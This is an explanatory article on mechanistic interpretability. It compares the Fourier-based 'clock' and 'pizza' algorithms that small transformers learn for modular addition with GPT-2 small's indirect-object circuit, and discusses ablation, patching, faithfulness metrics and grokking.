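# Two neural-network circuits compared: modular addition in small transformers and indirect-object identification in GPT-2

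## Circuits, algorithms and the ways to test a match between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the procedure the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Two of its best-known results concern very different networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap round to zero at 113, much as hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. They reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the network's method, which uses sines and cosines. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, completes sentences in which one person hands something to another. For example, "Mary" is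 the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 components, but their account failed the hardest of their own tests. These results raise the questions of when a procedure describes a network exactly and when only roughly, and why these two networks differ in this respect.

### The parts of a transformer

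Both networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the addition network, each number is one token. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries the token's position in the input.

After the embedding, each position has a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every later component takes the current total as input and adds its output to it, so the total at any point is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. The stream does no processing itself, but components affect one another through it.

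Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector through simple nonlinear units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP, for 144 heads in all. The addition network has a single layer with four heads.

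A final table, the unembedding, converts the running total into logits, one score for each possible output. The higher an output's logit, the more probable the network makes it. For the sentence about Mary and John, the relevant quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Circuits and algorithms

A neural network can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those components and connections that produces one behaviour. Researchers choose how fine the components are. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions, while other studies use single neurons. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit practically, as any small set of components and connections that performs the task nearly as well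 as the whole model, or at least recovers a good part of its performance. Under this definition, what counts as a circuit depends partly on the method used to find it.

An algorithm is a stated procedure that can be written down without mentioning any network. For indirect-object identification, Wang and colleagues give one in three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, place such explanations at the algorithmic level, which keeps the sequence of operations and leaves out the engineering details. A full explanation needs both the algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the "what" and the "where".

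Sun and Toneva (2026) show in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that an algorithm and the circuit that implements it can vary separately. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10 or its reverse, and the other two count and look for duplicates. They coded each procedure by hand as a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each that had different weights and architectures but followed the same procedure. All 600 networks were right more than 96% of the time. We can therefore infer little about a network's procedure from its good performance on the task, or about its weights from its procedure.

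### Removing a part

Researchers test whether a part of the network contributes to a behaviour by ablating it. They replace the part's output with something uninformative, run the rest of the network as usual, and check whether the behaviour changes. The result depends a good deal on the replacement, which is usually zero (zero ablation), the part's average output over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its output on a different input (resample ablation).

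A toy network with three parts shows how much these can differ. Each part contributes a number, and the network answers "yes" if the sum is above zero and "no" if it is below. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the inputs and "no" for the other half.

| Part | Output on "yes" inputs | Output on "no" inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −4 | −4 | −4 |
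| Sum | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The effect of removing part A depends on what replaces its output. If the replacement is zero, the sums become −3 and −5, and the network answers "no" to everything. If it is A's average output, the sums become 1 and −1, and every answer is still right, though the margin is a third of what it was. If it is A's output from an input of the opposite kind, the sums become −1 and 1, and every answer is wrong. Saying that a network "needs" part A therefore means little without specifying the replacement.

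Part C's output never changes, so mean and resample ablation have no effect on it. Zero ablation changes the sums to 7 and 1, which makes the network get every "no" input wrong. C holds no information about the input, but it supplies an offset that the network needs to use A's output. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information about which name it is.

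Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same thing in a network whose algorithm is known, because a compiler had translated a short program into its weights. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Under zero ablation that connection belongs to the circuit, and under resample ablation it does not. Neither result is a mistake. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. In their view, a researcher who wants the GPT-2 circuit to include whatever determines that the next word is a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes that for granted should use mean ablation.

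*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many different replacements. The two give the same average score in the toy network, where effects simply add up, but different scores once a later part responds nonlinearly. Suppose a network stores numbers as points spaced evenly round a circle. The average of those points is the centre, which represents no number, so mean ablation feeds the later parts a value that never occurs when the network runs normally.

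### Swapping a part between two inputs

Resample ablation is one use of a more general technique, activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one chosen component with its saved value, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, any such shift must be related to which landmark is named.

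The direction of the swap determines what it tests. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary for it. The two tests often disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two parts that feed a third. If the third needs both (an AND gate), restoring either one alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, so the sufficiency test misses both. If either is enough (an OR gate), the behaviour survives when only one is corrupted, so the necessity test misses both. GPT-2 small has backups of the OR kind, heads that begin to copy names only after a researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so.

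A successful patch therefore supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even if changing certain parts changes the behaviour, those parts are not necessarily the mechanism, since other pathways may produce the behaviour equally well.

### Measuring how well a description fits

The usual test of a whole circuit turns ablation round. One keeps the circuit, ablates everything outside it, and compares what is left with the full model. Faithfulness is the closeness of the two. Wang and colleagues measured it through the logit difference, and Miller and colleagues write the measure as a percentage:

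faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference of the circuit) ÷ (logit difference of the full model)

If part A of the toy network is the circuit and B and C are held at their averages, the sums are 2 and −2, compared with 3 and −3 in the full network. The right answer leads by 2 instead of 3, so faithfulness is 67%. If A and B are the circuit and C is set to zero, the right answer leads by 7 on "yes" inputs and trails by 1 on "no" inputs. The average lead is 3, the same as in the full network, so faithfulness is 100% even though the circuit gets half of its answers wrong. Averaging over inputs can therefore give the same score to a circuit that matches the model on every input and to one whose errors cancel.

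Scores also depend on which connections the experimenter keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this, on a sequence-copying task, with keeping only the circuit's own connections. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

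Variance explained is the share of a measured quantity's variation that a formula reproduces, calculated as one minus the average squared error divided by the variance. It requires no ablation. In the toy network, the scores 3 and −3 have a variance of 9. A formula that predicts 2 and −2 is off by 1 each time, so it explains 1 − 1/9, or 89%, of the variance, whereas the same numbers gave a faithfulness of 67%. Squaring the errors makes moderate ones look small. Nanda and colleagues report that a sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in their network's logits, but the typical error is still about 22% of the typical variation, the square root of the unexplained 5%. A good fit also does not show that the network uses the quantities in the formula, which is why they ran ablations as well.

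### Three meanings of "exact"

People who call a network's algorithm exact may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

- *Exact answers*: the network gives the correct answer on every input. This is a fact about the network and the task, and would hold even if nobody had described the network at all.
- *Exact outputs*: the description reproduces what the network puts out on every input, mistakes included.
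- *Exact parts*: the description accounts for every internal part that matters to the behaviour, with nothing relevant left in the remainder.

Each of the three can hold while the other two fail. In the toy network, which has exact answers, the description "part A, with the rest held at their averages" gives the wrong scores and leaves out B, which supplies a third of the margin.

Now suppose the network has a flaw. On a rare third kind of input the right answer is "yes", but A contributes 2, B contributes 1 and C contributes −4, so the sum is −1 and the network answers "no". A table with the entries 3, −3 and −1 gives this network's outputs exactly but mentions none of its parts. Sun and Toneva point out that such a trivial description, which treats the whole model as a single box, is always available. A different description might list A, B and C with their correct contributions, except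 that it rounds A's 6 down to 5. This description is exact about the parts, since none is missing, but not about the outputs, since it predicts a score of 2 instead of 3 on ordinary "yes" inputs. The network also still gets the rare inputs wrong.

A circuit that does a task well can look like a good account of a model that also does it well, even when their outputs differ. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores circuits against the model's own choices, counting right and wrong choices separately. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2 model repeated 80.3% of the model's right choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

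*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that trained networks can also have this problem: in some small networks, several different circuits each replicate the network's behaviour with zero error. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar but less exact result in Pythia, a family of open language models. They ran the same automated search three times under the same conditions and found circuits that did the same job, although between 27% and 79% of the connections appeared in only one or two of the three runs. So a perfect match of outputs does not establish which parts the network relies on. The phrase "that matters" in the definition of exact parts is also ambiguous without a specified measure and type of ablation. Part C matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, and part B matters to the toy network's scores but never to its answers.

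The modular-addition network's answers are easier to check exhaustively than GPT-2 small's. Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a researcher can run every one. It isn't possible to list every sentence about one person handing something to another. Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 such sentences from templates, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A circuit that always picked the right name would therefore disagree with GPT-2 small on about seven sentences in a thousand.

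## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830 pairs of numbers, and tested it on the other 8,940 or so. It passed, which it could not have done by only memorizing the training pairs, so it must have learned some way of adding. They then looked for that method in the weights.

### Training and a long delay before success

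Each input has three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, as one logit for each of the 113 possible results. The network has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons.

Cross-entropy loss and weight decay shape the weights during training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training pairs. A network that gives all 113 results the same probability has a loss of 4.73. The loss approaches zero, without reaching it, as the network becomes more certain of the right answers, so larger logits, and hence larger weights, always lower it further. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

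The network trained for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs before rising to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. Researchers at OpenAI had reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking. Grokking depends on the amount of training data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the sums reached high test accuracy almost at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had still not reached it when training ended.

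The final test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough to show that the network adds every test pair correctly. When the network answers wrongly, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. One such pair among the 8,940 would raise the average loss to about 0.00008, more than 300 times the reported figure.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

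The method can be pictured on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. For a frequency k, the network places the number a at mark k × a, going round the dial as many times as needed. The angle of that mark is w × a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same mark.

Nanda and colleagues call this Fourier multiplication. Later researchers call it the clock, to distinguish it from the "pizza" method that *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes in similar transformers, though some doubt that the two are really separate. It has four steps:

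1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights score each possible result c by its distance from that angle:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
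4. The network adds up the scores from its different frequencies, and the result with the highest total wins.

Most of this is easy for a neural network. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can store the sines and cosines. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, and the output weights can store those too. Only step 2 requires the network to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, which a layer of weights can't do by itself.

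For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 goes to mark 700, which is six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 goes to mark 1,120, which is nine full turns and 103 marks. The remaining 22 and 103 marks add up to 125, which is one full turn and 12 marks. The number 17 also lands on mark 12, since 14 × 17 is 238, which is two full turns and 12 marks. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80. From these, the formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum, which are the values for mark 12.

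The right answer, 17, therefore gets the highest possible score, 1. But 25 lands on mark 11, right next to it, and scores 0.998. At this frequency, a difference of 8 between two numbers becomes 112 marks, one short of a full turn, so the scores of 17 and 25 barely differ. Other frequencies separate them better. At frequency 35, for example, they are almost on opposite sides of the dial, and 25 scores −0.990.

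The trained network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, which simplifies what the network does, the scores are:

| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The wrong answer that came within 0.002 of the right one now scores only 1.40, against 5 for the right answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 16 away from the right answer, at 2.59. To give 17 a probability of 99% with frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,400, but with five frequencies, multiplying by 3 is enough. Larger multipliers require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so weight decay favors using several frequencies.

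These five frequencies have no mathematical advantage over the others. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and a network that used all of them equally would give the right answer a score of 56 and every wrong answer −0.5. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points and got three or four key frequencies each time, mostly different ones. Simpler networks without attention can use a much larger share of the available frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on addition modulo 23, and its 512 neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. They also found that each neuron starts training with a random mixture of all frequencies, which then grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron tends to be one that started out strong, with its input and output waves already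 close to the right alignment.

### Finding the steps in the weights

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and shows how much of each frequency the list contains. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding and found appreciable amounts of only six of the 56 frequencies. Five of these are the key frequencies, and later parts of the network make little use of the sixth.

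The attention heads do some of the multiplying. At the equals sign, each head pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so it divides its attention between the two numbers. The share that goes to the first number follows a formula with a single frequency:

share = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

The constants α and β differ from head to head. The formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance in each head's attention. The head then multiplies this share by the vector for the number, which consists of sines and cosines. The result contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), which step 2 requires. Two of the heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52.

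The other two heads together seem to amplify all five key frequencies. Both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so when one attends more to the first number, the other attends more to the second. Their combined attention to each number stays constant. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate for it.

Most neurons in the MLP specialize in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The weights from these neurons to the logits are divided by frequency in the same way. For example, the 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

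Taken together, the weights from the neurons to the logits read the neurons' activity along just ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency. Whatever the weights contain beyond these ten has less than 0.55% of their overall size. If the account is right, the activity along each direction should match one of the formulas in step 2. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

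44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. The formula calls for equal coefficients, and these are nearly equal. A single term, 44.1 cos(w(a+b)), explains 93.2% of the variance along this direction, and the figures for the other nine lie between 93.5% and 98.2%.

### Replacing parts of the network with formulas

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these sines and cosines by replacing or removing parts of its activity and measuring the loss again.

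| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all Fourier components of the logits except those of the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
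| Remove the neurons' activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons raises the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions raises it above 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from these directions, because the removal leaves everything else the neurons do in place.

More surprisingly, four of the replacements improve the network. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits cuts the loss by 70%. The percentages are large because the original loss is so small. On a typical test pair, that 70% drop lowers the probability of a wrong answer from about 24 to 7 in 100 million. By the same calculation as before, every version in the table except the last still gets every test pair right.

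The improvement shows that something outside the description slightly hurt the network's performance on unseen pairs. It also shows that the description isn't a perfect copy of the network, which would have had the same loss. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Correct answers alone don't establish the description, so the evidence for it comes from the weights and from the effects of removing parts.

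Nanda and colleagues leave out of their account a path that the network does use, in which the residual stream carries the attention heads' output past the MLP and straight to the unembedding. Setting this path to zero leaves accuracy unchanged but nearly quadruples the loss, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Setting it to its average triples the loss, so the path supplies more than a constant offset. Nanda and colleagues argue that an increase from such a low baseline doesn't matter. This seems reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network gets its answers, but less convincing if the aim is to account for every part that affects its confidence.

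The fit also varies a lot between networks. Nanda and colleagues ran the same analysis on networks with other amounts of training data, two layers, or primes other than 113, and found versions of the same method in all that learned to add. Three frequencies explain 99.0% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the sums, but two frequencies explain only 63.9% in one trained on 80%. Both networks have a test accuracy above 99.95%, so a network can add almost perfectly even when the formula fits it loosely.

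### How the method replaced the memorized answers

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they used two measures to look for its beginnings earlier in training. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, so it is low once the trigonometric method works, whatever else the network is doing. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs. It is low when the network has memorized those pairs, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and removing a few makes little difference.

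For the first 1,400 epochs, the network is memorizing, and the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. This means that the network gradually comes to rely on the trigonometric method, even for pairs it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

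The test loss drops only in the last phase, cleanup, which runs from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. By then the method is already in place, but on unseen pairs the memorized solution still adds large, meaningless contributions to the logits. As weight decay removes the memorized solution, the total size of the weights falls sharply and the model begins to answer unseen pairs correctly. The jump in test accuracy that makes grokking look sudden therefore comes at the end of a gradual process.

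Later experiments support the claim that the method forms before the network can use it on new sums. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 97 and gave some of them wrong answers for 30% of the training pairs. The networks given wrong answers got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. Swaroop then in effect did by hand the cleanup that training would never have completed, replacing each neuron's weights with clean waves that had the same main frequency and phase. Accuracy rose to 95.8%, and a control with random weights showed that the procedure itself had not supplied the method.

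A transplant experiment in *ExPLAIND* (2025) tested which part of the network holds the method. The original network, a transformer that adds modulo 113, took 1,939 steps to reach full test accuracy. A new network given its trained attention layer and the first half of its MLP, with random weights everywhere else, generalized within 200 steps and skipped memorization. The study concludes that in the final phase the embedding and the output weights adjust to a mechanism that the middle of the network already contains. On this account, cleanup includes adjusting the outer layers as well as removing memorized answers.

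Training loss is a poor guide to any of this. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the sums modulo 113 with a different update rule. In all ten runs, training loss rose while accuracy on unseen sums approached 100%. Cross-entropy also measures confidence, so the loss can rise when a network becomes less confident about the training pairs, even if it still gets them all right. In simpler networks without attention, but not in the transformers, they also found that the internal features supported accurate answers thousands of updates before the network's output weights used them.

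### Why weight decay favours the general method

The network needs larger weights to memorize more pairs, but the trigonometric method needs no larger weights for ten thousand pairs than for a thousand. Nanda and colleagues suggest that with enough data, the trigonometric method therefore reaches a given loss with smaller weights, and that weight decay shifts the network towards it. The network memorizes first because memorizing is easier to begin, whereas the trigonometric method needs several parts that are each of little use until the others exist.

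The results with other primes fit this explanation. With 53 in place of 113, there are fewer pairs to memorize, and the networks generalized only after the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With 401, there are many more pairs, and the networks learned the general method straight away.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea into a theory with testable predictions. They define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given total size of its weights. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical size. Below that size, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing. They continued to train such networks on smaller datasets, and test accuracy did collapse. Near the critical size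 they expected a mixture of the two circuits, and found a network whose test accuracy jumped late in training, but only to 83%. These results are better evidence for the theory than its fit to ordinary grokking, because the theory predicted behaviour that nobody had seen before.

Grokking doesn't require weight decay, although weight decay plausibly explains the cleanup in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. They reported that their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization, a constraint that discourages complicated solutions. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced such failures to rounding errors. Once a network has memorized its training pairs, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits. Eventually the logit of the right answer gets so far ahead that the computer, working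 with limited precision, rounds the loss to exactly zero, and much of the signal that drives learning disappears. Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that avoids this problem. Their networks then grokked addition modulo 113 without any weight decay, even as their weights grew.

### The remainder

Cleanup may not remove all memorization. Varma and colleagues describe the typical end state as a strong general circuit alongside a weak memorizing one. In their mathematical model, the memorizing circuit can vanish or survive at low strength, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. Loss drops by 70% when only the key frequencies remain, which would make sense if the network still held some memorized material.

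Memorized answers can be separable from what a network has learned in general. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks that memorized wrong answers to some sums while learning to add correctly in general. Pruning the neurons responsible for the memorization made the networks worse at reproducing the wrong answers and better at the other sums. With weight decay, all the neurons learned general representations instead.

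But some of the remainder may come from the trigonometric method itself. For their own network, He and colleagues show that a single neuron produces the cosine the method needs together with two unwanted waves. Neurons with different phases cancel most of the unwanted part when their outputs are added together. The cancellation is incomplete even in an idealized version of the network, with every frequency present and phases perfectly balanced. The logits then have extra peaks at twice each input, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 50 + 80, these would be at 100 and at 47 (160 − 113). The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has attention heads and only five frequencies, so its by-products will differ, but its neurons also produce waves that the method doesn't need. The loss figures don't separate the effect of these waves from that of leftover memorization.

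It is also unclear what the other 79 neurons do, the 15% that no single-frequency formula fits well. Nanda and colleagues left these 79 running as usual when they replaced the other 433 with formulas, so that experiment doesn't show what the 79 do. Keeping only the ten directions is more informative, because it removes anything the 79 do outside those directions, and the loss falls by half. They might still contribute along the ten directions. In Swaroop's networks, silencing the neurons without a clear frequency changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. If the 79 are similar, they matter very little to the answers, though accuracy doesn't capture changes in the network's confidence.

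The more serious gap concerns multiplication. The attention heads compute some of the products in step 2, and the MLP has to compute the rest. But each MLP neuron only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that formulas containing products fit the neurons' activity, but not why ReLU neurons would produce those products.

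Part of the answer is that a curved or bent function can take the place of multiplication. Squaring a sum gives (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. He and colleagues tested whether ReLU works similarly by replacing it with other functions in a trained network. With the square, the fourth power or the absolute value, the network still got every sum right. With a straight line or the cube, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The functions that worked give the same output for an input and its negative, and ReLU is the average of the straight line z and one of these functions, |z|. This explains where products can come from in a network without attention, but not how the hundreds of neurons in an MLP combine to give such accurate cosines and sines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* had already examined that question for transformers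 that use the pizza method.

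## The pizza method in networks with constant attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and found that a small change to the architecture could produce a different method. Model B has ordinary attention and adds angles, like the clock. Model A has constant attention, which means every head gives both numbers the same weight, whatever the numbers are. In the clock network, the heads do some of the multiplying because their attention depends on the numbers. Model A's heads can't do this, yet the model also gets every sum right.

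### Reading a sum from a midpoint

With constant attention, the MLP receives little more than the sum of the two numbers' vectors. Model A places the numbers on circles, as the clock does. Halving the sum of two points on a circle gives their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

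On a 12-hour dial, 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 12 + 5 all make 5. The midpoint of each pair lies on the same line from the centre, pointing halfway between 2 and 3, because half of 5 is 2.5. The pairs 8 + 9, 7 + 10 and 6 + 11 make 17, which is also 5 on the dial. Their midpoints lie on an extension of that line on the other side of the centre, halfway between 8 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on.

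In symbols, with w = 2πk/p for frequency k and modulus p, the midpoint of a and b is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The last bracketed term is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front of it depends only on the difference between a and b. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and if the factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

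The MLP then doubles the angle. This turns half the sum's angle into the whole angle, and it brings the two ends of each line together: half past two becomes 5, and half past eight becomes 17, which is 5 again. The output weights score each possible result c as they do in the clock, which gives

score of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's score is the same without the first factor. On the 12-hour dial, that factor makes some sums much harder than others:

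| Pair | Right answer | Score of the right answer | Lead over the next-best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 12 and 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With the clock method, the right answer would score 1 and lead by 0.13 in every row. The pizza method fails on 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, so the method can't tell these three pairs apart with only one circle, even though their sums are different.

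Absolute values are enough to approximately double an angle, without multiplication. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, one passing on x when it is positive and the other passing on −x when x is negative. For 2 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.93), and |0.25| − |0.93| is −0.68. The same subtraction with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.35. The point (−0.68, 0.35) lies at an angle of 153 degrees. The exact angle for 5 o'clock is 150 degrees and the neighbouring hours are 30 degrees away from it, so 5 is clearly the closest hour.

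The factor that weakens opposite pairs is hard to avoid. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the two numbers' sines and cosines contains cos(w(a−b)/2) if it treats the numbers alike. The networks that He and colleagues studied also add the two inputs before the neurons. In their idealized version, where neurons square their inputs, the factor appears squared:

cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

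The last two terms are the source of the extra peaks at twice each input.

### Telling the pizza from the clock

Zhong and colleagues use two measures to separate the methods. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. It is 100% if the two responses always point the same way. Model A scores 99% and Model B scores 33%. Model A's score rules out the clock, because in the clock's formula the logit responds differently to the two numbers. But the score is weak evidence for the pizza, since a network that adds the two vectors before the MLP will score high almost regardless of what the MLP does next.

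Distance irrelevance is more informative. In the pizza method, the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the two input numbers. The measure is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B scores 0.85.

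Zhong and colleagues also compared the formulas directly with the logits. They kept only one circle of Model A's embedding at a time and computed all 205,379 logits, one for each combination of two input numbers and a possible result. For each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explains about 75%.

The clock formula's 75% is not evidence that Model A is partly a clock, because the clock and pizza formulas have largely the same shape. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of their variance.

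To see when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention rates ranging from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). In one-layer networks of a fixed width, the clock method replaces the pizza method as the rate rises, and this happens at a higher attention rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, which still produces only one weight per pair of positions. The boundary isn't strict, since after several tries they obtained a very wide network with ordinary attention that scored 0.16 on distance irrelevance, well within the pizza range.

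How the inputs enter the network also matters. Zhong and colleagues trained some attention-free networks on the two vectors side by side instead of on their sum, and distance irrelevance was generally very high. Sager and colleagues also feed the two numbers in side by side, and all their networks that generalized had a distance irrelevance above 0.97. These results seem to show that different architectures learn different algorithms, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the variants share one underlying algorithm.

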